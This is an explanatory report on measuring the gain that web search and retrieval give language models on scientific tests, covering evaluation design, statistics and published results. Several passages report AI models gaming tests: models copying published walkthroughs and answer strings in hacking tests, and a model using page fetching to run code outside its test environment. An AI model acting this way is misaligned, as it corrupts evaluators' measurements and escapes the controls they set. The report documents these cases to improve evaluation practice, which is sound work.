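# How much retrieval and web search improve language models on scientific reasoning tasks

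## What is compared when a model answers with and without search

Large language models are programs that generate text after training on very large collections of writing, including scientific papers. A model can answer a question in chemistry or genetics from what it retained in training, or it can first consult outside text from the web, a database of papers or supplied documents, which researchers call retrieval. To measure how much retrieval helps, researchers give the same model the same questions with and without it, and subtract one score from the other. The difference is hard to interpret because it combines gains and losses. On a 100-question test, a gain of ten points can come from a model that corrected ten wrong answers, or from one that corrected twenty but missed ten questions it had answered correctly without retrieval.

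### Answering from memory

In the closed-book condition, the model receives only the question, without search, documents or other tools. Training has adjusted billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts the next fragment of a text well, and its scientific knowledge is stored in those parameters. The model writes its answer one fragment at a time, and many current models write out a long stretch of reasoning first.

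Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing. It cannot remember a result that appeared later, though it may be able to derive it. Models also fail to recall some facts from before the cutoff. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked commercial models 783 short factual questions about matters settled before the models' cutoffs. Without search, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered 41% correctly. Something similar seems to hold in science, where *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) identifies recovering relevant knowledge from a model's own parameters as a critical bottleneck. So a wrong answer without search does not prove that the fact was missing from the model's training data.

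### The search loop

A model has the same parameters and the same memory with or without search. With search, the software around the model lets it write a query instead of an answer. The software runs the query and adds the results to the model's input, usually as a list of titles with a few lines of preview. The model can then answer, try another query, or open one of the pages, which adds that page's text to its input. This repeats until the model answers or the software stops it.

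*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) used a typical search setup. Each search listed five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The model could open any listed page but received at most 6,000 characters of it, or roughly a thousand words, so a value deep in a paper's appendix might never reach the model. After 20 rounds, the software removed the tools and required the model to answer.

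Listing a source, opening it and using it are separate steps, and a model can fail at any of them. When Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, their models often did not open it. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer-bearing documents found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only an estimated 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). The tasks were hard look-up puzzles, not science questions, and the experimenters had planted a wrong guess earlier in the conversation, so the effect sizes may not carry over to scientific reasoning, although the distinction between finding a source and using it should.

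In many commercial systems, the model also decides whether to search. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of Kale's 783 questions and answered the rest from memory, although search was available for all of them. A score reported "with search" therefore often includes answers the model gave without searching.

### What the model can reach

Web search reaches the widest range of material, including journal articles, preprints, lecture notes, forum posts and sometimes copies of the test question itself. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), the paper behind the scientific test set DeR2, points out that search results vary with the date, the region and the state of the search engine's index, and that pages move, change or disappear. It treats this instability as a reason to avoid the open web in controlled tests.

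A paper index is a searchable database restricted to research papers or their abstracts. The restriction excludes a lot of low-quality material, but it also excludes useful sources, such as a textbook chapter or a detailed forum explanation that may answer the question. An index of abstracts is even narrower, since an abstract can report a result without giving the derivation or the table of measurements.

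An experimenter can give a model documents without any search by putting the texts directly into its input. Each DeR2 question comes with a fixed library of 6.5 documents on average, some containing what the model needs and others on the same topic but unhelpful. The models have no web access and don't write queries or choose links, so a wrong answer can't result from a bad query. DeR2 therefore tests only reading, selection and reasoning.

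Many scientific questions and their answers are made from a published paper, called the source paper. For DeR2, doctoral students chose theoretical papers from 2023 to 2025 in their own fields, wrote a question about each paper's main problem, and listed the concepts needed to solve it. They then assembled a library of documents, starting from the works that the source paper cites, and checked that none of them gave the answer away. A model working from such a library has to derive the result, whereas a model searching the open web with the same question might find the source paper and copy the result. Both would count as successful retrieval, although they are very different achievements. The web-searching model's chances of finding the source paper may depend on recognition, which is whether it can identify the paper from the question without any tools.

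### Missing facts and missing reasoning

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), one of two sets of expert questions used often in this field, has 448 four-way multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. The best model in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public table of scores, reaches 95.45%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

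Humanity's Last Exam is broader, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, required questions to be "non-searchable" and accepted only those that several frontier models, the most capable general models of the time, answered incorrectly.

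Neither label shows whether search helps a model. The 34% on GPQA is the score of people outside the field who had a search engine and half an hour. A page of graduate physics that is useless to them may be enough for a model that can follow it.

A sample question from GPQA requires both a fact and reasoning. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the task is to pick, from four energy differences, the one that would let an observer tell the two levels apart. The fact is that a short-lived state has a spread of energies of about ħ divided by its lifetime, where ħ (the reduced Planck constant) is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The solver has to recognize that this relation applies, and then that the shorter lifetime gives the larger spread, about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so the energy difference must be well above that. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts,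 is large enough. Any search engine will return the relation to someone who searches for it by name, but most of the problem is recognizing that it is needed.

Humanity's Last Exam includes a question about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Answering it takes almost no reasoning. The anatomy has to come from either the model's training or a description in the literature, and a search that finds such a description provides nearly everything needed to answer.

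Retrieval directly supplies the fact needed to answer the hummingbird question. It can help with a chain of reasoning only indirectly, for instance by finding a worked derivation of a similar problem, and the model must still work out how the derivation applies. DeR2 separates the need for knowledge from the need for reasoning by testing each question under four conditions: the question alone, the question with a list of the necessary concepts, the question with the relevant documents, and the question with those documents mixed among unhelpful ones. A model that fails on the question alone but succeeds with the concepts lacked knowledge, while search would not have helped a model that fails even with the concepts. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* describes models that name the right concept and restate it correctly but fail to carry it out as a procedure.

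DeR2 filtered its questions, so its results don't show how often this happens in science at large. A question was generally kept only if a model without web access failed all three attempts at the question alone and, once given the concepts, succeeded at least once and failed at least once. This rule removes most questions that need only a fact and most that need only reasoning.

The need for knowledge and the need for reasoning also overlap somewhat. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, consistently benefit from knowledge added to their input. It also reports that improving a model's written reasoning helps it recall relevant knowledge. Longer reasoning can therefore supply some of the knowledge that a search would, so a model that reasons at length may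 gain less from searching.

### The retrieval gain

The retrieval gain is the score with retrieval minus the closed-book score, for the same model with the same settings on the same questions. Settings matter because they can change the score without any retrieval. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in a UK government library of model tests, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a score of 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, while Vals AI reports 86.6%. The two testers used different prompts and perhaps different amounts of reasoning. Taking the closed-book score from one tester and adding search to the other's setup would put the measured gain off by about 21 points.

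A simple formula splits the gain into its parts:

gain = (1 − a)·f·u − a·h

Here *a* is closed-book accuracy, so 1 − *a* is the share of questions the model misses without search. For each of those questions, *f* is the chance that search finds a usable source, and *u* is the chance that the model then uses it correctly. The product (1 − *a*)·*f*·*u* is the share of all questions that are corrections, meaning the model gets them wrong closed-book and right with retrieval. The chance that search turns a correct closed-book answer into a wrong one is *h*, so *a*·*h* is the share that are regressions.

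For example, if *a* = 0.5, *f* = 0.4, *u* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.04, the model misses 50 of 100 questions closed-book. Search finds a usable source for 20 of those 50, and the model then answers 14 of the 20 correctly. With search, it also misses 2 of the 50 questions it had answered correctly without it. The score rises 12 points, from 50 to 62.

With the other three values fixed, the gain shrinks as the model's memory improves, from 21.6 points at *a* = 0.2 to 2.4 points at *a* = 0.8. Above *a* = 0.875, search lowers the score. The best models reach 95% closed-book on GPQA Diamond, so search can add at most 5 points there.

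On the 681 questions where Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to search, Kale found that it had answered 243 correctly closed-book and 438 incorrectly. Search corrected 295 of the wrong answers and made 33 of the right ones wrong. In the formula, *a* is therefore about 0.36, *f*·*u* about 0.67 and *h* about 0.14, which gives a gain of 38 points on those questions. Two annotators sorted a sample of the failed searches by cause, and in about 15% of them the model had found the right information but not used it in its answer. If that proportion holds for the 143 questions that stayed wrong, *f* is roughly 0.72 and *u* 0.93. One would expect a high *u* for simple factual look-ups, where the source states the answer outright, but there is no reason to expect it for the quantum states.

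*h* is also not a fixed trait of a model. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports an experiment in which models searched BrowseComp-Plus, the collection of look-up puzzles that Pagadala and colleagues used, after every document that supported an answer had been removed. This sets *f* close to zero, and the formula reduces to a loss of *a*·*h*. Every model did worse than it had closed-book. On a scale that counts a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5 from memory and 8.0 when it searched the stripped collection, while Kimi-K2.6 scored 25.5 and 2.3. The implied values of *h* are about 0.82 and 0.91. Few real searches find so little, but the result shows that *f* and *h* can be linked, so search may do the most damage when it finds nothing useful.

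The formula sorts the changes in a score after the fact and does not predict results for another model or set of questions. It leaves out cost and time. It attributes every correction to a source, although a model that guesses on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time and may miss a question on one run and get it right on the next. Guessing would produce roughly equal numbers of corrections and regressions between two closed-book runs, and the formula would count the corrections under *f*·*u* and the regressions under *h*. It also does not separate answers the model derived from answers it copied from a page where somebody had posted the solution. Its terms are averages, so they can hide differences between subjects. If search finds a source for eight in ten of the missed biology questions and for none of the missed mathematics questions, and there are equally many of each,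 *f* is 0.4, just as it would be if search found a source for four in ten of both.

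## How to set up the comparison

The same model can solve 7 or 27 of the same 40 problems depending on what it may look up, so an evaluator has to decide what the result is for before choosing the conditions. The closed-book condition tests what a model can work out alone. Frozen retrieval, which limits search to a fixed set of documents that were public before a chosen date, tests what it can do with legitimate prior literature. If the answer was first published after that date, the model can read the background but not the solution. The live web, as it stands on the day of the test, shows what a user with an internet connection could get from the model. A copied answer is a success for that user, but it doesn't show that the model could solve a problem that nobody has solved yet.

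*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends writing down a test's purpose and defining what it measures before choosing the questions. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of official evaluators in nine countries and the European Union. For retrieval, the definition has to include what the model may read, because the gain from searching a fixed set of documents is a different quantity from the gain from searching the live web, even for the same model on the same questions.

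### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Testing a model without search can make it look safer than it is. Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. Attackers have internet access, so a model that fails without search because it lacks one published technical detail may succeed when they use it. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), acknowledges that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic condition for measuring the "ceiling" of what a model can do.

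CAISI restricts internet access in its own tests. It runs coding tests offline, and in cybersecurity tests it allows only software installation and a list of approved sites. It adopted these rules after finding that two OpenAI models had looked up published walkthroughs for old hacking-competition puzzles and, in some cases, copied the secret string that solves the puzzle. Real targets have no published walkthroughs, so scores on these puzzles with open web access overstate the danger a model poses, though scores without web access may understate it. The best solution is probably to write new tasks, keep them unpublished and allow access to the live web. For older tasks, evaluators can at least report scores with both restricted and open access.

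The International Network advises evaluators to disable internet access where it isn't essential. This sounds stricter than CAISI's remark about the ceiling, but the two are compatible if "essential" depends on the purpose of the test. There is no settled standard yet; CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft of voluntary guidelines in January 2026 and asked for comments. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026) says the draft treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice.

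An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what a malicious user could already do, by comparing people who have the model with people who have only their usual resources, such as internet search. Even a well-measured retrieval gain does not show this, because if the model only finds a page that anyone could have found, the gain may be large and the uplift close to zero.

### OpenFrontiers as a worked protocol

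*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used all three access conditions to test seven models on 50 research problems in mathematics. Mathematicians or AI systems had solved 40 of the problems in 2026, and the other 10 were still open. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A problem counted as solved only if two independent checking programs accepted the proof, so the standard was the same in every condition and didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

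Each attempt ran in a sealed computing environment with a three-hour limit. The model could run Python and test its own proofs there, but its commands had no network access. Yao and colleagues call the condition without retrieval "closed-book", although the model could still use these tools and didn't have to answer from memory alone. In the other two conditions, separate software outside the sealed environment fetched documents for the model and logged the requests, so only retrieval differed between conditions. The experimenters also removed the commercial providers' own web-search tools from the closed-book and frozen conditions, since a model could otherwise have run searches that their software would not have recorded.

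The frozen condition covered arXiv (a preprint server), Wikipedia, the paper index OpenAlex and the question-and-answer site MathOverflow as they stood before January 6, 2026, a week before the earliest known solution. The software served the last version of each page from before the limit and checked every search hit against that text, because a date filter on search results would not have excluded later edits to older pages. For example, a 2024 preprint can acquire a new version that cites the solution, and a search engine that indexes current text will match it. The software also excluded OpenAlex's preprint records because the index sometimes merges them with later ones, which can attach a newer abstract to an older entry.

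In the live-web condition, the software logged every web address and compared it with the known locations of each solution. An evaluator who records only the final answers cannot make this comparison afterwards.

The table shows how many of the 40 solved problems each model produced an accepted proof for. The first number in each cell is from runs that ended when the model stopped working. The second is from runs in which the software kept resuming the session, usually until time ran out or the model submitted a proof.

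| Model | Closed-book (with code) | Frozen retrieval | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 24 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 / 7 | 2 / 5 | 15 / 27 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 15 / 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 15 / 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 13 / 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |

Across all 14 runs, the models made 560 attempts in each condition and solved 28 problems closed-book, 25 with frozen retrieval and 181 on the live web. Frozen retrieval beat closed-book in two runs, tied in eight and trailed in four (the paper's text gives three, but its table shows four).

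These results don't show that older literature is useless to these models, because almost all the problems were too hard in both conditions. Three problems with short solutions account for 44 of the 53 successes, so there were few problems where a useful paper could have changed the result. Some models also spent little time on the problems. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could stop at any time, half of its frozen-retrieval attempts ended within about 24 seconds.

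In 167 of the 181 successes with live web search, the model had fetched a known source of the solution, which helps explain why the benefit from search looks so large. For 34 of the 40 problems, a complete Lean proof was already public. No model solved one of these problems, a question of Paul Erdős's about sets of integers, in 28 attempts without the live web. With it, models succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts, each time after opening the problem's web page or a discussion thread that linked to the proof. Yao and colleagues treat the live web as a leakage reference, meaning that they take the gap between live-web and closed-book results as an estimate of how easy the answers are to find and as little evidence of whether models can rediscover them.

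Discarding every live-web attempt that fetched a solution does not give a fair score, because models often look up solutions to problems they could have solved unaided, and those attempts are discarded too. Only 14 successes remain, half the closed-book total, and it is hard to believe that web access halved the models' mathematical ability. A separate frozen condition avoids this problem.

Solutions can also leak into the closed-book condition through training. An AI system had supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solutions, and a later model from the same company may have learned from that work. Yao and colleagues therefore also report scores that exclude problems the model's developer had helped solve and problems whose solutions appeared by the model's knowledge cutoff. This leaves 15 problems for GPT-6.1-sol. The results follow the same pattern as before, with 4 solved closed-book,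 3 with frozen retrieval and 12 on the live web when the software kept resuming the model.

### Search alone, or search with code

Many published comparisons add several tools at once. In *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (2026), models answer 64 materials-science questions first without tools and then with literature search, passage reading and calculation. This is a reasonable test of a research assistant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because an improvement could come entirely from better arithmetic.

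Separating the effect of search from that of code takes four conditions: no tools, code only, search only, and both. If the scores are 50, 58, 53 and 62 respectively, search adds 3 points without code and 4 with it, but a report that gives only the first and last scores shows a gain of 12. An evaluator who can run only two conditions should give the model code in both, as OpenFrontiers does, or in neither.

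A test of supplied documents needs its own control, because adding even useless text to a model's input may change its answers. Pagadala and colleagues gave their models either documents with evidence for the answer or neutral documents, probably on the same topic, matched in length to within 10%. The difference between the two conditions therefore comes from the evidence rather than the length of the input.

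Supplying the right documents also helps explain why a model scores poorly with search. *CORTEX* (2026), a test that draws on documents from different fields, has four conditions: closed-book, a single search, repeated searches, and the two documents that contain the answer supplied in the input. A model that does well with the supplied documents but poorly with search is failing to find them. The supplied-document condition estimates *u* in the formula for the retrieval gain without requiring the model to find a source.

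### Optional search and uptake

An evaluator can require the model to search or just allow it to. Optional search measures the performance a user of the product will get. Forced search comes closer to measuring how much the retrieved text helps, but it also makes the model search on questions it would have answered correctly without searching, which creates more chances for a right answer to become wrong.

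When search is optional, the evaluator should report uptake, the share of runs in which the model searches. Models may not search even when they can't answer correctly without it. Kale wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs, and gave the models search without telling them to use it. The four models searched on between 87.5% and 93.9% of the questions, and got every question wrong when they didn't search. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on roughly two thirds of the questions it searched for, but its accuracy as a product was 60.8%, measured over all 288 questions.

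The two averages can also differ when search is only sometimes useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 87% of Kale's 783 questions about older facts. Its accuracy rose by 38 points on those questions, but by only 33 points over all 783, from 41.4% to 74.7%. The overall gain was smaller because there was no gain on the other 102 questions, of which the model got about 80 right with or without search available.

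Both averages are correct. The 33 points measure the effect of making search available, and the 38 points measure how much search helped on the questions where the model used it. Forcing the model to search on the other 102 questions would probably help by much less than 38 points, because it already knew most of those answers.

A third comparison, between questions on which a model chose to search and questions on which it did not, is misleading. With search available, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 78.6% of the questions it answered without searching, 77.7% of those on which it searched once and 35.1% of those on which it searched twice. Closed-book, it was right on about 79% of the questions it didn't search for and 36% of those it did. This suggests that it mostly skipped the search on questions it could already answer, and it presumably searched a second time when the first search had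 failed. Kale takes the decline as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can harm performance, but the difference in difficulty is a simpler explanation. A comparison of runs with and without search has to use the same questions in both, or it will mostly measure how hard the questions were.

### Prompts, budgets and graders

The instructions should be the same in both conditions except for the explanation of the tools. This includes the answer format and any advice on how to think. The closed-book prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* included the rule "Do NOT overthink or repeat yourself." A rule like that in only one condition could shorten the model's reasoning there and change the measured gain for reasons unrelated to retrieval.

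Unequal prompt tuning can also distort the comparison. If an evaluator spends a week improving the search instructions and an hour on the closed-book ones, the measured gain will partly reflect the extra work. The International Network recommends tuning on different questions from those in the final test. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave only 40 to 60 questions for measuring the gain, which is far too few. For a test this small, it would be better to tune on questions from elsewhere.

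The evaluator should also specify in the prompt which uses of the web are allowed. CAISI once told models not to look up "additional vulnerability details" in a hacking test, then realized that this seemed to forbid downloading the target software's source code, which human researchers do routinely. It rewrote the rule to permit the source code and forbid published analyses of the flaw. A scientific test could permit earlier papers and forbid searching for the question itself. Some models will follow such a rule more faithfully than others, so the evaluator has to check the logs or block the pages.

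The model's effort affects the comparison as much as the wording does. In OpenFrontiers, resuming the sessions raised the number of problems Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved from 0 to 4 closed-book and from 6 to 24 on the live web, so the gain from the live web grew from 6 problems to 20. Evaluators should use the same reasoning setting in both conditions and report it, along with the time or text used in each. Effort can still differ under the same setting, because reading search results takes up part of the budget. If the model uses three times as much text with search, a closed-book run with a comparable allowance would show how much of the gain comes from the extra work.

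The same provider should also serve the model in both conditions. Providers sometimes serve the same model with different input limits or with its parameters stored at lower precision, and either can change the score.

The same grader should score the answers from every condition, preferably without being told which condition each answer came from. This is easy for multiple choice and for Lean proofs. It is harder when another language model grades free-form answers, since answers written with search often contain links and citations, which may raise their grades. The evaluator can remove the links and citations before grading and have people check a sample of the grades.

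### Search limits and repeated runs

Every search test needs a limit on calls, and published limits vary widely. Kale allowed two searches per question, while Pagadala and colleagues allowed 20 rounds of searching and reading. Two searches may be enough to look up who led a company in 2016, but not to trace a result through several papers. More searching can also lower scores. When *CORTEX* moved from one search to repeated searches, most models improved, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 13.2 points. Testing at least two limits is therefore worthwhile. If the score is still rising at the higher limit, the measured gain is a lower bound on what search could provide.

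The amount of text each search returns also matters. In the materials-science test, a search returned at most five passages of 500 tokens each, or roughly 2,000 words in total.

When the aim is to compare models, they should all search the same collection. *LiveBrowseComp* used a single search service for every model and acknowledges that a model's apparent skill may partly reflect what that service covers. *SciLENS* (2026) gave every research agent it tested the same offline database of 12 million papers and no web access. This removes differences between search services, but it means the results don't describe the commercial products, which come with their own search.

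*Inspire* (2026), a test of literature search for open research problems, logs its runs in a way that others could copy. For each run, it records the queries and returned documents in order, any tool errors, the number of calls and how the run ended. Failed runs score zero. A rule like this is necessary because runs with search have more ways to crash or time out. An evaluator who drops the failures compares all the closed-book answers with only the search runs that completed.

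Models also give different answers to the same question across runs, even at settings meant to remove randomness. OpenFrontiers made one attempt per problem in each condition, so its differences of one or two problems between closed-book and frozen retrieval could easily be chance. *LiveBrowseComp* made four attempts per question both with and without search, and reported the average score and the share of questions solved at least once. The average usually measures the gain from retrieval better. On four-option questions, a model guessing at random has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four tries, which leaves little room for search to raise the share solved at least once.

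### The paired calculation

Suppose a model answers 500 questions once closed-book and once with retrieval. Retrieval changes 60 answers from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong. Accuracy therefore rises by (60 − 35) / 500 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

To find the uncertainty, give each question a value of +1 for a correction, −1 for a regression and 0 for no change. The average of these values is 0.05. The average of their squares is 95 / 500 = 0.19, because corrections and regressions both square to 1. The variance is therefore

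0.19 − 0.05² = 0.1875

and the standard error of the gain is

√(0.1875 / 500) ≈ 0.0194

or 1.94 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is 3.8 points, so it runs from about 1.2 to 8.8. Retrieval probably helps this model on questions of this kind, but the data fit a gain of 2 points about as well as one of 8.

The calculation works because both scores come from the same questions, so pairing them removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. If an evaluator instead treated scores of 60% and 65% as results from two unrelated sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points and the interval would run from −1 to 11 points, which includes zero. Readers can't do the paired calculation if a paper reports only the two accuracies, without the counts of corrections and regressions.

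Small tests remain a problem even with pairing. At the same rates of correction and regression, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would give an interval from about −1 to 11 points. Estimating the gain to within one point either way would take about 7,200 questions. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), the same model scored 0.94 points higher with one retrieval system than with another on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. The paired 95% interval ran from −3.70 to 5.80, so the paper rightly does not name a winner.

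With repeated runs, the evaluator first averages the results within each question. If a model is right in one of four closed-book runs and three of four runs with retrieval, that question contributes +0.5. The evaluator then calculates the standard error from the spread of the 500 differences. Treating four runs of 500 questions as 2,000 separate questions would make the confidence interval too narrow. Questions made from the same source paper are also not independent, since a search that finds the paper may help the model answer all of them. The evaluator should therefore group questions by paper when calculating the standard error.

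The formula is also unreliable when very few answers change. GPT-6.1-sol solved seven problems closed-book and five with frozen retrieval when the software kept resuming it. The fewest changes that could produce this drop are two regressions and no corrections. If each change were equally likely to go either way, two changes would go the same way half the time. With counts this small, McNemar's exact test on the corrections and regressions is a better choice than the interval above.

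## How much web search, paper indexes and supplied documents add

Search raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on Kale's short factual questions by 33 points. Gains on science tests are mostly smaller. Search combined with other tools added 4 to 8 points to recent Claude models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Retrieval added up to 15 points to GPT-5.4's score on a set of college-level problems, but one of the sources tested added nothing on a set of biomedical questions. The gain depends largely on whether the source contains the kind of information the question needs.

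### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Anthropic tests its models on Humanity's Last Exam with reasoning alone and again with tools. The first three pairs of scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1. The fourth comes from an online summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Difference (points) |
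|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |

The exam's 2,500 questions are enough to measure gains of this size. A reader can only estimate the uncertainty without knowing how many wrong answers the tools corrected and how many right answers they made wrong. If tools changed the result on a fifth of the questions, the 95% interval for Fable 5.1's gain would be about 2.4 to 5.8 points for a single run, and narrower for the average of five runs that Anthropic reported. The gain is very probably real, but a difference of a point or two between two models' gains may not be.

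Tools narrow Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 from 4.3 points to 1.4. Fable 5.1 presumably remembers, or can work out, some answers that Opus 5 needed a search or a program to find. It also has fewer wrong answers to correct, but this explains only a small part of the narrowing. Tools recovered a net 16% of the questions that Opus 5 missed. The same rate would have added 6.3 points to Fable 5.1's score, but tools added only 4.1. Search and code probably help least on the questions that Fable 5.1 still misses. Some of those questions may also have a wrong answer in the key, in which case tools can't help.

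The gain is even smaller on ArXivMath, a test with less room for improvement. Its research-level mathematics problems are made from the abstracts of recent preprints. On the 49 problems from June 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, scored 91.33% without tools and 93.88% with them. With four runs of each problem, that is five more correct answers out of 196.

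### Why these pairs do not isolate retrieval

With tools, Fable 5.1 could search the web, open pages, run code and call its tools from inside a program. Comparing its scores with and without tools doesn't show how many of the extra correct answers needed only code. A question about how many whole-number solutions an equation has within some range, for example, would need only code.

Code can produce very large gains without search. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on Chartography, a set of 100 tasks that require reading specialized charts. The model's score rose from 42.6% to 86.2% when it had a computing environment and an image-cropping tool but no search tool. Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam could have a similar source, since that test also includes questions with images, although most of its questions are text.

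Removing the code tool might not be enough to separate the effect of search from the effect of running code. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with unrestricted page fetching could run its own JavaScript outside the test environment by sending it to public web services. The company then limited the fetch tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as search results and links on opened pages. An evaluator who wants to test search alone needs a similar restriction.

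Fable 5.1 may also have used more tokens (fragments of text) with tools than without, although the limit was one million in both conditions. Anthropic plots accuracy against cost per question for each condition, from low to maximum effort, which allows a comparison at equal cost. The pairs in the table come from maximum effort and are not matched for cost. Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens with tools, and its software condensed the conversation every 50,000 tokens so that it could keep going. This may partly explain its larger gain.

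### Why the gains cannot be compared across laboratories

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 57.2% for the model on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The table has no score without tools, so nobody can calculate the gain from them. Fable 5.1 scores 60.9% without tools, but that doesn't show that search does little for GPT-6 Astra, whose gain depends on its own score without tools. Tools would add about 12 points if GPT-6 Astra scored 45% without them, but only about two if it scored 55%.

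OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting, while Anthropic reports an average over five runs at maximum effort. Picking the highest of several scores raises the result slightly, because the highest score partly reflects luck.

Some developers test only on the 2,158 text questions and leave out the 342 with images. A model that answers 60% of the text questions and 40% of the image questions correctly would score 57.3% on the full exam instead of 60%. The gain from search could also differ, since a search engine may help less when the question depends on a picture.

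The rules for catching copied answers affect only the score with search. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam, has another model review the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if the model retrieved it from a source about the exam. This can understate the gain from search, because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly without help. A developer that blocks fewer sites will tend to report a larger gain. The choice of grader probably matters less. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers both with and without search, so if it is too lenient, most of the error should cancel out in the difference.

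Mixing scores from different evaluators would be worse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 53% on the exam and that the model refused 9% of the questions. Subtracting that score from Anthropic's with-tools score would give a gain of 10.8 points instead of 6.0.

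### Changing only the source

*Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of text by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same three question sets and changing only the source. The sets were ChemBench, which has 2,785 chemistry questions, PubMedQA, which has 500 questions about the findings of biomedical papers, and SciBench, which has 580 college-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

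The model answered without retrieval and then with each of four sources: web search, arXiv, an unnamed commercial service for searching scientific literature, and the Large Knowledge Model (LKM), which Huang and colleagues built. LKM is a database of about 1.4 billion claims that a language model extracted from papers, along with the premises and reasoning steps that lead to each claim. A search of LKM returns a self-contained claim, the reasoning behind it and a link to the paper, whereas an ordinary paper index returns abstracts or passages from which the reader has to work out the argument.

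| Question set | No retrieval | Web search | arXiv | Commercial service | LKM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemBench | 64.8% | 70.9% | 71.1% | 72.8% | 74.1% |
| PubMedQA | 77.2% | 81.0% | 76.6% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| SciBench | 76.2% | 86.9% | 87.1% | 88.6% | 90.9% |

LKM raised GPT-5.4's scores by 9.3, 4.2 and 14.7 points. Plain web search raised them by 6.1, 3.8 and 10.7 points, so it would give a user most of the benefit.

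Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they report no paired confidence intervals for their scores, but the totals are enough to show that some of the gains are statistically significant. With LKM, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 259 more ChemBench questions and 85 more SciBench questions than it did alone. Both gains are large enough that the 95% interval would exclude zero no matter how many individual answers switched between right and wrong. The gain on PubMedQA is 21 questions, and the interval would include zero if more than about 116 of the 500 answers switched.

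LKM's lead over the commercial service is less certain, at 35 questions on ChemBench, one on PubMedQA and 13 on SciBench. If the two sources led to different results on more than about 320 of the ChemBench questions, or 44 of the SciBench questions, the confidence intervals for those leads would include zero. That much disagreement is quite possible, given how much models' answers vary between runs. LKM's developers also ran the test themselves, and several of them work for DP Technology, a Beijing company. An independent repetition with paired results would be more useful than more precise scores from this test.

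The arXiv result on PubMedQA is the clearest sign that the source has to suit the subject. GPT-5.4 got three more questions wrong with arXiv than without retrieval, a difference well within chance, while every other source raised its score by about four points. ArXiv mostly holds papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. PubMedQA's questions come from biomedical papers, whose abstracts are on the open web, so a web search can find the study a question is about.

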